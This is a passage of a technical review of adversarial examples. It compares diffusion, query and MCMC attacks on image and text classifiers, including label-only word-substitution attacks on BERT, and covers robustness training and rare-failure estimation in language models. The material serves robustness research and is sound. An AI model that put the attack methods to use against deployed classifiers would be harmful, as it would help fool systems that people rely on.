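| Classifier guidance alone, random target | Class label | 31.4% |
| NatADiff, random target | Class label | 51.8% |
| Classifier guidance alone, similar target | Class label | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, similar target | Class label | 64.3% |

PGD raised the error rate by only 1.6 points over unaltered photographs, while the other networks misclassified almost two thirds of the pictures from NatADiff's best version. Part of that gap probably comes from the generated pictures themselves. Collins and colleagues report that classifier guidance alone hardly changes a generated picture, adding only the kind of small perturbation that PGD makes. PGD's perturbations barely transfer, yet the other networks misclassified 31% of the pictures made with classifier guidance alone.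 The networks might have misclassified many of these pictures without an attack.

The error rate on unguided pictures from the same diffusion model would settle this. Without that figure, it is safer to compare NatADiff with classifier guidance alone, since both start from a class label and use the same model. NatADiff beats classifier guidance by 20 points when the target class is random, and by 25 when the target is the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one.

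Those points may include pictures where the target label is defensible, like the coffee mug beside the corgi, because the prompt asks for both classes. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues argue that methods with very high transfer tend to put visible features of the target into the image, which conflicts with keeping the original identity. Collins and colleagues say poor image quality also inflated the success of their targeted attacks on ViT-H, a large transformer, where the pictures contained artefacts.

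PGD is also a weak baseline for transfer. Its examples are fitted closely to one network and, according to *IDATA* (2026), pixel-bounded attacks are sensitive to common preprocessing. Other pixel-based optimisers are designed to reduce these problems. Chen and colleagues tested two of these optimisers on eleven networks. PI-FGSM lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 44.3%, and S²I-FGSM lowered it to 41.9%. Two attacks that use diffusion models, DiffAttack and NatADiff, lowered it to 39.4% and 34.3%. Accuracy was therefore only 2.5 to 10 points lower under the diffusion attacks than under the pixel attacks, although the pixel attacks damaged image quality more.

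Comparisons among the optimisers have the same weakness. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, found that several later gradient-based methods did no better than VMI-FGSM, an older attack that stabilises its updates. It attributes this to unfair comparisons in the original papers. The best gradient-based method in the benchmark combines optimisation with sampling, drawing random points around the current image to look for flat regions.

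### A search that begins with the product formula

Chen and colleagues get the strongest black-box results here. They start from the product formula but search along a deterministic denoising path instead of sampling from the formula. Their attack first inverts a photograph into a diffusion latent, then denoises it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attack queries the victim model and changes the latent to raise the probability of the most likely wrong class.

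Six query methods were tested on 1,000 images and eleven victim models. The best method used only the signs of estimated gradients and made at most 120 queries at each of six points, or 720 per image. It reduced the victims' average accuracy to 12.1%. The best transfer attack, APA-GC, which combines surrogate gradients from several denoising steps, reduced it to 17.7%. With 360 queries, the query attack reduced accuracy only to 21.3%, so it needed the larger budget to beat APA-GC. Across three random seeds, the 720-query attack's average varied by about 0.3 percentage points.

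The two attacks had different access to the victim model. A transfer attack never queries it, while the query attack queries it up to 720 times and stops as soon as an image succeeds. The result shows that querying a victim can beat transferring examples from a surrogate, but not what the diffusion model adds to a query attack. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same search on pixels, using the same budget.

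The latent search caused most of the drop in accuracy, so the result does not favour sampling over optimisation either. With 60 queries per point, the search alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 20.8%. Steering the denoising towards the class ResNet-50 ranked second, without the search, left accuracy at 85.2%. Using both lowered it to 14.2%. The generative model mainly kept the images realistic.

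Chen and colleagues also measured image quality. Their best unguided attack had an FID of 59.6, compared with 72.0 for APA-GC and 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. These automatic measures don't establish that a person would give the picture the same label. Weak attacks can also score well on them when the averages include failures. SimBA, for example, had the best similarity to the originals of any query method, but it left the victim models 79.6% accurate with the smaller budget.

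Adversarial images that are too close to the decision boundary can stop working when they are saved. One rival attack used only the victim model's output labels and moved along the boundary towards the original photograph. More queries improved its image quality but raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 37.9% to 45.2%, because saving the images with 8-bit pixel values returned many of them to the correct class.

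### What one example costs

The sampling attacks in these experiments are slow. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues report that, on an H100 processor, DiffAttack takes 12 seconds per image, ACA takes 20, NCF takes 30 and each sampler takes 75. Even if the 75 seconds cover all ten draws, single-image sampling takes about 127 seconds per successful example, compared with 14 for DiffAttack. If they cover only one draw, the sampling time rises to about 1,270 seconds.

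Fine-tuning takes a further 20 minutes for the single-image model. For the concept model it takes eight hours, after 20 minutes spent generating extra pictures. An attacker can reuse a model for other targets, so over the experiment's 30 targets this time averages 40 seconds per example for the single-image model and nearly 17 minutes for the concept model. If every attack uses a new photograph, as in the earlier ImageNet test, each one needs its own fine-tuning. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 photographs would occupy one processor for two weeks.

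Chen and colleagues timed more methods on a single L40 processor with ResNet-50, leaving out the time to load the models.

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | 0.09 |
| S²I-FGSM | 1.2 |
| Their query attack, 720 queries | 12.2 |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 |
| APA-GC | 82.9 |
| NatADiff | 90.3 |
| ACA | 115.3 |

ACA takes 20 seconds in one paper and 115 in the other. The papers used different processors, and Chen and colleagues include the time ACA takes to invert each photograph before the attack starts. Such timings are useful for comparing attacks within the same table, but comparisons across tables are unreliable.

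Someone who needs only one working image, as the seller of a banned weapon might, may accept eight hours of preparation. Preparation time matters more when producing thousands of examples, and the pixel-based optimisers are hundreds or thousands of times faster.

### What a fair test would hold equal

The missing experiment would compare an optimiser and a sampler using the same generative model, attack loss and weights. The optimiser would minimise L from several random starts, and the sampler would draw from the matching Gibbs distribution, with checks that its chains approach that distribution. Running both with a narrow and a wide distance distribution would cover the untried case of an optimiser that is allowed to change the pose and background.

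A fair comparison would also give both methods the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues compared ten draws with a single DiffAttack run. Reporting each method's success after one, five and ten attempts would show whether an optimiser's restarts fail together as often as a sampler's draws do. For transfer, the rule should use only the surrogate classifier, because choosing the pictures that fool the second network requires querying it.

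Computation is harder to match. Ten draws of 250 steps use 2,500 classifier gradients, while DiffAttack takes 30 attack steps. But each DiffAttack step also backpropagates through the denoising process, so a fair budget would count evaluations of both the diffusion model and the classifier.

People should judge every picture without knowing which method made it, following instructions set beforehand on whether colour, pose and background may change. They should say whether the picture still shows the original subject and whether the target label would also be correct. A picture would count as a success only if it fooled the classifier and the judges answered yes to the first question and no to the second. Tuning the methods to equal human scores, as in the MNIST experiment, would then prevent one method from succeeding more often by making less recognisable pictures.

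The test also needs images sampled with c = 0, which no classifier has influenced, put through the same selection. Their error rate is the part of each result that is not due to the attack. Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole objects, because the 780 examples in the targeted experiment involve only 26 objects, with 30 targets each. If a few of those objects are unusually easy to disguise, treating the examples as independent will make a chance result look precise.

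## Worst case or distribution: measuring and training robustness

An attacker needs only one image that fools a classifier, but a developer deciding whether to release the classifier may also want to know how common such images are. Optimisers help to determine whether any allowed input fools the classifier. The share of allowed inputs that fool it is a property of a distribution, so estimating that share calls for sampling.

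### Failures too rare for random testing

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define this share as a probability. Let s(x') be the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct class's logit, so that the classifier errs when s is zero or more. The tester also chooses an input model p, for example the uniform distribution over all images within ε of the original. Then

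failure rate = probability that s(x') ≥ 0 when x' is drawn from p.

They give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, and it is probably too large for formal verification. The manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use, and a failure rate helps with that decision.

Suppose one perturbation in a million causes an error. The chance that n random draws find no error is (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% only after about 3 million draws. A single error also gives a very rough estimate of the error rate. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, the tester needs about 100 errors, or about 100 million draws.

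### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues reduce this cost by breaking the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from p and compute s for each.
2. Set a level L that a fixed fraction of them reach, say the top tenth.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by M Metropolis–Hastings steps that never let s fall below L.
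5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level. When the level reaches zero, multiply together the fractions that survived.

If p is uniform and the proposals are symmetric, the chain in step 4 accepts a proposal if it is an allowed input with s at or above L, and otherwise stays where it is.

For example, if s follows a Gaussian with mean −4.75 and standard deviation 1, the failure rate is one in a million. Keeping the top tenth each time puts the levels at about −3.47, −2.43, −1.66, −1.03, −0.49 and 0, and the estimate is 0.1⁶.

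With N = 1,000 and M = 100, reaching the last level takes about 500,000 evaluations of the network. If the samples at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate. Plain random testing needs about 18.5 million evaluations for the same precision. The copies resemble one another, so the real error is larger, but running more steps reduces it. Splitting's advantage over random testing grows as failures become rarer. At a rate of one in a trillion, splitting needs twelve levels instead of six, while random testing needs a million times as many draws.

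If no allowed input fools the classifier, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report a rate of zero. This result is statistical and doesn't prove that the classifier is safe. The samples move towards inputs where s is already high, so they may miss a small, isolated set of failures elsewhere, just as an annealed chain can end in the wrong region.

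Any failure the method finds is real, and the final inputs are approximate samples from p restricted to inputs that fool the classifier. An attacker using a uniform distance distribution and the Carlini–Wagner margin would approach the same distribution by raising c2. Webb and colleagues report that their method matched formal verification results on benchmark problems and also ran on larger networks.

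Their method doesn't use gradients. Adding them takes some care, because when p is uniform the density at each level is flat, so a Langevin step has no gradient to use. One solution is to replace the hard levels with Gibbs distributions. If f is the margin, which is zero for every input that fools the classifier, the average of exp(−c2·f) over p falls towards the failure rate as c2 grows. A tester can raise c2 in stages, use Langevin or Hamiltonian steps at each stage, and multiply the ratios between successive averages. This average is the normalising constant Z of the adversarial distribution, which samplers are usually designed to avoid computing.

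### One verdict, two very different rates

PGD can find a failure in a few steps, but it doesn't measure how rare that failure is. If a linear classifier takes images with 3,072 pixel values, its weights all have the same size m, and each pixel value can change by at most ε, then uniform random changes shift the output with a standard deviation of 32·ε·m. The worst change shifts it by 3,072·ε·m, or 96 standard deviations.

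Suppose classifier A errs when the shift in its input exceeds one standard deviation, and classifier B errs when it exceeds ten. Under random Gaussian changes, A fails 16% of the time and B about 7 times in 10^24. FGSM fools both in one step, so its success doesn't show this difference. The share of successful PGD restarts doesn't show it either, because that share depends on where the search leads from each starting point.

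The failure rate is also limited, because it depends on p. A classifier that almost never fails under independent pixel noise may fail often when the whole image gets darker. Using a published rate to judge safety therefore requires an argument that p resembles the conditions the classifier will meet.

### Between the average and the maximum

Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. It uses the q-norm of the loss:

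(average over δ of loss(x + δ)^q)^(1/q),

where δ is a random perturbation. At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, it approaches the essential supremum, which is the maximum apart from perturbations with zero probability.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead let the tester ignore a chosen share ρ of the perturbations. Their measure is the smallest number u for which

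probability that loss(x + δ) > u is at most ρ.

When the loss only records whether the answer is right or wrong, the classifier fails on an image if more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations fool it.

The two measures differ greatly when failures are rare, for example when the loss is 10 for one perturbation in a million and 0.1 for all the others.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average (q = 1) | 0.10001 |
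| q = 2 | 0.1005 |
| q = 10 | 2.5 |
| q = 100 | 8.7 |
| Ignoring a share ρ = 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Ignoring a share ρ = 0.0000001 | 10 |
| Maximum | 10 |

Robey and his co-authors object that the q-norm takes too much computation to use during training and that q has no clear relationship to robustness. The example supports both objections. A thousand random draws would miss the bad perturbation 99.9% of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.1 for every q. A value of 2.5 at q = 10 is also hard to explain to a user.

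They also discuss a soft maximum, (1/t)·log(average of exp(t·loss)), and say its gradients become unstable in deep networks when t is large. The gradient of the soft maximum with respect to the network's weights is the average gradient of the loss over perturbations drawn from a Gibbs distribution with energy −loss and temperature 1/t, so training on exact samples from that distribution minimises the soft maximum. As the temperature falls, this approaches training on the worst perturbation.

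The tolerance ρ is easier to interpret. Robey and colleagues prove that, in some high-dimensional settings, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on clean data as the best possible classifier, which isn't true of worst-case robustness. They also prove that it needs no more training data than ordinary learning does. On CIFAR-10, their method beat every baseline by six percentage points when tested for robustness to 99% of the points in the allowed set.

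This measure is a weak test of a classifier with many inputs. To be right on 99% of random changes, the linear classifier above only has to withstand a shift of 2.33 standard deviations. It can therefore pass at ε = 8/255 even if an attacker can fool it with changes of 0.2/255. The gap widens as the number of pixels increases, which helps to explain why the conflict with clean accuracy can disappear in high dimensions.

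### Training against a distribution

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimise the adversarial risk on the training images, using PGD to approximate the maximum loss for each image. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) replace the search for one perturbation with a search for a distribution of perturbations. They first write the maximum as the smallest number t such that loss(x + δ) ≤ t for every perturbation δ, which gives infinitely many constraints. As is standard for such problems, each constraint gets a non-negative multiplier. The multipliers for each image must integrate to 1, so they form a probability density λ.

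Their Proposition 3.1 states that adversarial training is equivalent to minimising, over θ,

average over training images of [max over λ of the average loss when δ is drawn from λ].

The average loss can't exceed the maximum, but it can come as close as we like if the density λ is concentrated near the worst perturbation δ. The new inner problem is linear in λ even when the loss has many local maxima in δ. But λ assigns a value to every possible perturbation, so searching this huge space is still difficult.

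Proposition 3.2 gives a formula for the best density:

λ*(δ) = max(0, loss(x + δ) − μ) / γ.

Perturbations with a loss below μ get zero probability, and the others get probability in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ. The constant γ makes the density integrate to 1.

For example, let δ range from 0 to 1 and let the loss equal δ. The average loss under λ* is 0.667 at μ = 0, 0.967 at μ = 0.9 and 0.997 at μ = 0.99. No density can reach the maximum of 1, because the loss is highest at a single point. Proposition 3.2 states the formula for λ* as an exact solution to the original problem, but its proof adds a limit on how concentrated λ may be. The formula solves this constrained problem and only approaches a solution to the original one as the constraint is loosened.

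### The Langevin algorithm and its PGD limit

The right values of μ and γ are unknown in practice, so the algorithm, called DALE, sets μ to zero and samples from a density proportional to the loss. It repeats the update

δ ← P( δ + η · sign( ∇log loss(x + δ) + √(2ητ)·ξ ) ),

where P returns δ to the allowed set, τ is the temperature and ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution. There is no Metropolis–Hastings correction. The pseudocode in the 2021 paper leaves out the sign, while the version in Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes it.

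At τ = 0 the noise disappears. The gradient of the log of the loss is the gradient of the loss divided by the loss. Since the loss is positive, the two gradients have the same signs. With cross-entropy as the loss, the update is PGD, or FGSM if it runs for only one step.

The noise does very little even at the published settings. On CIFAR-10 its coefficient, √(2ητ), was 0.0001. Because the noise is added inside the sign, it can change the step direction only for pixels whose gradients are about that small. Robey and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.1 and found that robustness began to fall above 0.0001. If DALE used the same step size as their PGD baseline, 2/255, the temperature was about 0.0000006.

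Exact samples from the stated density would probably make poor training data. In the one-in-a-million example, a density proportional to the loss raises the probability of the bad perturbation only to about one in 10,000. The average loss over these samples would be 0.101, hardly more than under random noise. DALE probably works because it samples at such a low temperature that it behaves like an optimiser.

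They also plotted the perturbations along the two directions in which MNIST images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less than PGD's along the second direction, which they took as a sign that DALE finds stronger perturbations. But a perturbation's strength depends on the loss it causes, which the plot doesn't show.

### What improved on CIFAR-10

DALE also limits the loss on clean images by giving it a weight ν, which rises while the loss is above the limit and falls while it is below. The table compares ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack, and MART gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong.

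| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, clean-loss limit 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.2 | 86.8% | 49.3% |

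With the loosest limit shown, DALE beats MART by 1.9 points under attack and 3.2 on clean images. When ν is fixed, DALE loses its lead under attack, even though it still uses the sampler. Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's robustness depends on adjusting ν during training, which is part of the constraint rather than the sampler.

The fixed-weight versions still have much higher clean accuracy than TRADES, which is surprising because the objectives are nearly the same. TRADES puts a weight of 6 on its penalty, which is equivalent to fixing ν at about 0.17. Noise this small is unlikely to explain a difference of about six points. One possible cause is that TRADES's objective is six times larger, which acts like a higher learning rate with weaker regularisation. The published experiments don't include a run of DALE at zero temperature but otherwise unchanged, which would show what the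 noise contributes.

DALE takes about as long to train as TRADES and about 1.5 times as long as PGD training. According to the 2021 paper, DALE outperforms the best existing methods. The thesis makes the weaker claim that it "performs similarly, and in some cases outperforms" them.

DALE also seems to undergo robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then declines as training continues. In the run that Robey plots, test accuracy spiked near round 150 of 200, when the learning rate first dropped. Robey therefore reports results from the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images. The thesis also presents BETA, a training method that gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. BETA showed no such decline but needed more computation.

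### Uncertainty about the attacker

Another reason to train on a distribution is that the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, represent this uncertainty with an adversarial channel, p(x' | x, θ). This is a distribution over the corrupted inputs an attacker might produce from a clean input x and a network with weights θ. For training, they assume that the label depends on the corrupted input, so

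p(y | x, θ) = average of p(y | x', θ) over x' drawn from the channel.

Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with a prior to give a distribution over network weights. If the channel always returns the worst input and the defender keeps only the best set of weights, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

The exact formula can penalise failures only lightly. Suppose the channel produces two corrupted inputs equally often, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The exact formula averages these probabilities to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. To make training practical, Arce and colleagues average the logarithms instead, which gives a loss of 1.20. Their approximation therefore penalises the bad case more heavily than the exact model does, which suits a defender.

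They tested several channels on MNIST, allowing changes of up to 2 in L2 distance. Every defended network in the table was trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, except the one trained on a mixture of attacks, for which they don't give the proportion.

| Attacks used in training | Clean images | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| One-step attack | 87% | 44% | 14% |
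| One-step attack plus Gaussian noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a second, trained network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

Adding Gaussian noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, which is good evidence that randomness improves training on one-step attacks. The network in the last row also did fairly well without training on PGD examples.

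These results don't show that training on a distribution beats worst-case training, because the adversarial training baseline used only one-step attacks, and one-step training is known to be weak. In the 2021 experiments by Robey and colleagues, an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples got 98.1% right under FGSM but only 13.0% under ten-step PGD, while a network trained on PGD examples got 93.1% right under the same PGD attack. Those tests used a different distance and different networks, but a baseline trained on 50-step PGD might also have done much better than 14%.

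The framework also covers a test-time defence. It weights each training image by the probability that the channel would have turned that image into the suspicious input, then averages the network's predictions for the training images using those weights. One version got 81% right under 50-step PGD and 89% on clean images. The defence has to store the whole training set and needs a formula for the channel's probabilities, which doesn't exist for many realistic attacks. Earlier defences that cleaned inputs, such as PixelDefend, lost most of their accuracy when attackers searched for inputs that fooled the complete system.

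### An attacker doesn't draw at random

A strong objection to these averages, from people who study worst-case attacks, is that a real attacker searches for failures, so making them rare doesn't make them hard to find. In the linear example, FGSM fools classifier B as quickly as classifier A, although B's failures are about 10^22 times rarer. Training that lowers the average loss over a broad distribution may leave these rare failures in place.

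The history of failed defences also supports stronger tests. According to course notes from the University of Pennsylvania, a major machine-learning conference accepted nine papers on empirical defences in 2018. Other researchers broke seven of those defences before the conference, and they broke another 13 defences in 2020.

DALE's CIFAR-10 tests used only FGSM and 20-step PGD. In Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD tests, switching to the margin loss lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points, more than twice DALE's lead over MART, so a stronger attack could erase or reverse that lead. Arce and colleagues relied on variants of PGD in their 2025 tests, and their only image-classification results are for MNIST.

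The highest recent CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, 74% to 75%, come from adversarial training with gradient search. Larger networks and extra training data account for much of the advantage over the ResNet-18 results, so the gap doesn't establish that training on a distribution is worse. But no distribution-based method described here has comparable evidence of robustness to strong attacks.

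The reply is weaker when nobody is searching for failures. If the pixel changes come from random sensor noise that matches the input model, classifier B will practically never make a mistake, and rejecting it because FGSM can fool it would be a poor decision. A camera exposed to both noise and attackers needs both a worst-case test and a failure rate measured under realistic noise.

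## Text, where inputs cannot be changed by small amounts

PGD and Langevin sampling both depend on changing the input in small steps. Pixel values can change slightly, but a word can only be replaced with another word, so neither method works on text in the form used for images.

A text classifier turns each word into a vector, and a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to that vector. But a step along the gradient, with or without noise, almost never lands on another word's vector. After a small step, the nearest word is usually still the original word. A large step may reach a new word, but the gradient describes the loss only near the original vector.

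The attacker can still use the gradient to find possible substitutions. If the gradient is g, replacing a word with vector e_old by one with vector e_new should change the attack loss by about g·(e_new − e_old). For example, if g is (−2, 1) and the current word's vector is (1, 0), a word at (2, 0.5) should lower the loss by about 1.5, and a word at (0.5, 1) should raise it by about 2. The attacker has to run the classifier on the new sentence to check the estimate.

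The Metropolis–Hastings rule needs no small steps, because it only compares the probabilities of two inputs.

### A Markov chain over sentences

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, built an attack on this rule. Their target distribution is

π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(t | x),

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives the sentence x, and C(t | x) is the victim's probability for the wrong label t. This is a product like the adversarial distribution, with fluency in place of closeness to the original.

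The attack goes through the sentence word by word and proposes to replace, insert or delete a word at each position. It uses a forward and a backward language model to shortlist 30 words that fit the gap. The white-box version also uses the gradient to rank the shortlist, and it only replaces words.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review positive and the attacker wants it labelled negative. The simplest kind of proposal swaps one word for a random word from a fixed list, so the reverse swap is equally likely.

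| Sentence | LM(x) | C(negative \| x) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Fluent candidate | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.12 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Clumsy candidate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.90 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The chain accepts the fluent candidate with probability 1.2/2 = 0.6 and the clumsy one with probability 0.09. If the random number drawn for the decision is 0.37, the chain accepts the fluent candidate and would have rejected the clumsy one, even though it already fools the classifier.

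Deletions need a correction because there is only one way to delete a given word, but the reverse insertion requires picking that word from the list. If the list has 30 words and the attacker tries insertions and deletions equally often, the ratio for a deletion must be multiplied by 1/30.

Zhang, Zhou and their co-authors compared the attack with a genetic search, which keeps a population of altered sentences, swaps words for others with nearby vectors, and filters the results using the victim model and a language model. The tests used 1,000 film reviews from IMDB and 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Perplexity measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, so lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

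| Task | Attack | Success | Average queries | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic search | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| IMDB | Black-box chain | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| IMDB | White-box chain | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |
| SNLI | Genetic search | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| SNLI | Black-box chain | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |
| SNLI | White-box chain | 88.6% | 525 | 332 |

On IMDB, the black-box chain succeeded exactly as often as the genetic search and used only 4% fewer queries. The gap on SNLI is larger, but there the chain could change what a sentence meant. One altered sentence put a device near a man's car instead of near his mouth, and the classifier correctly changed its answer from "follows" to "does neither". Volunteers confirmed that at least 96.7% of a sample of successful IMDB attacks kept their label, but there was no such check for SNLI. The volunteers also ranked 20 SNLI examples for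 fluency, and put the white-box chain last despite its low perplexity.

The meaning can drift because π does not depend on the original sentence. After enough steps, the chain's starting point would no longer affect its output. It would return fluent sentences with the target label, and that label would be correct for many of them. The attack avoids this by stopping at the first success and making at most 200 proposals, so its output is not a draw from π.

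The attack in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2024) varies the number of altered words as it runs, then uses a second Metropolis–Hastings stage to make the changes less noticeable.

### LBA: when the attacker sees only the label

Many online services return a label without a probability, so the attacker has no C(t | x) to put in the ratio. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling-based attack for this case that also uses few queries. The attack replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words where it can. Each later proposal puts a random synonym at one of the positions that still differ from the original text.

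The target is a product A·Q. Q rates the text's quality, with half the weight on how few words differ from the original and the rest on similarity of meaning, grammar and fluency. A replaces the missing classifier probability. For each position j, the attack counts how often changes there have accompanied a wrong label. If that count is f(j), then

A = exp(f(j)) / Σ_i exp(f(i)),

where j is the position that has just changed.

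LBA applies its acceptance test before it queries the victim, so rejected candidates use no queries. The next table shows results against BERT, a widely used language model, here trained to classify text. All the label-only attacks start from the same kind of initial example and have the same success rates, which range from 78% to 97% with the smallest budgets. They differ in how much of the text they change.

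| Texts | Queries allowed | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best label-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 50 | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 150 | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| News (AG) | 100 | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| News (AG) | 300 | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 600 | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 400 | 4.2% | 14.1% |
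| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 1,000 | 3.7% | 8.8% |

LBA helps most when queries are limited and texts are long. With 150 queries on the short reviews, its score for similarity of meaning is practically the same as that of the best competing method, at 0.874.

Ten volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of LBA's altered long reviews but to only 70.4% of the short ones. Both figures were the highest of the five attacks tested. Even so, LBA had probably changed the sentiment of some short reviews. GPT-4o's labels matched the originals for 91.5% of the unaltered short reviews but for only 66.2% of LBA's versions.

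The counts seem to help. Without them, 21.8% of accepted candidates fooled the classifier, compared with 28.8% for the full method. The share of changed words was 16.6% without the counts and 14.0% with them. However, the two versions may have had different query budgets, because Guo and colleagues say that the test used 100 queries, but the full method's figures are identical to its results with 50.

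### Does a changing target still define a distribution?

Guo and colleagues say that the usual convergence guarantee applies to LBA as its statistics accumulate. The formula for A doesn't support this, because it uses raw counts. Suppose changes at one position have produced a wrong label three times and changes at another have done so once. A is then e², or about 7.4, times as large for the first position. If both counts grow tenfold, to 30 and 10, the factor becomes e²⁰, or about 485 million. The target therefore keeps sharpening even after the relative frequencies have settled, as if the temperature were falling towards zero.

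Freezing the counts alone wouldn't fix this, because A depends on which position changed last. The same text can therefore have different target values depending on how the chain reached it. LBA also corrects for asymmetric proposals using similarity to the original instead of the probabilities of proposing each move. As printed, this correction slightly favours the less similar of two texts.

LBA's acceptance test is also unusual. It accepts a candidate if the acceptance ratio, capped at 1, exceeds a random number between 0 and β, but Guo and colleagues don't state β. A value above 1 would only slow the chain, since it would lower every acceptance probability by the same factor. With β = 0.5, the chain would always accept a text at least half as probable as the current one, so two neighbouring texts with probabilities in the ratio 3 to 2 would appear equally often.

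LBA is therefore a randomised search that learns which positions to try. A true sampler could learn during a warm-up and then stop adapting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) freezes its chain's step size after the warm-up so that the target distribution stays stationary.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Even very rare failures matter in a widely used language model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. A failure that affects one message in a million would then occur about 2,500 times a day. As with image classifiers, finding one example of a failure doesn't show how common it is.

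Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which the failure is common, and gives each draw x the weight p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change. Suppose only two inputs cause the failure, and they have probabilities of 3 and 1 in ten million under the real distribution p. If q draws them 30% and 10% of the time, each has a weight of one in a million. Together they make up 40% of draws, and all other draws count as zero, so the average is 4 in ten million, which is the failure's true probability under p.

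If q instead draws the second input only once in 10,000 tries, about 90% of batches of 1,000 miss it and give an estimate near 3 in ten million. A batch that includes it once gives about 13 in ten million. The estimate is still right on average, but most batches give one that is too low and a few give one that is far too high.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions and estimated how often a chosen token (a word or part of one) would be the model's top prediction. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls.

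One of their importance samplers uses a Metropolis–Hastings chain with the target

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(logit of the chosen token / T),

where T is a temperature. The chain changes one token at a time and uses gradients to choose likely replacements. The other sampler treats each position in the input as independent and adjusts q after every batch. Unlike LBA, it can keep adapting without biasing the result, because it weights each batch by the version of q that produced it.

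Both importance samplers beat two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal signals. The chain did better on larger models, where interactions between tokens probably matter more. But importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the output. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but you can calculate the hash's probability immediately by treating it as random.

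Their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so before scoring the estimates they applied an adjustment to all of them, which they fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the benchmark without this adjustment and found that the importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues used on images, to the network's internal signals. These signals are continuous, so small steps and Langevin proposals are possible again.

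Which method has the lower loss depends on how heavily the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates. Under Wu and Hilton's loss, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This favours the better of the extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate. Under squared error in the logarithm, which penalises both errors equally, splitting had a lower loss than that method at all three model sizes. Splitting is also biased, because the chain samples from a distribution fitted to the internal signals, and the fit can be poor in the tails.

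### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

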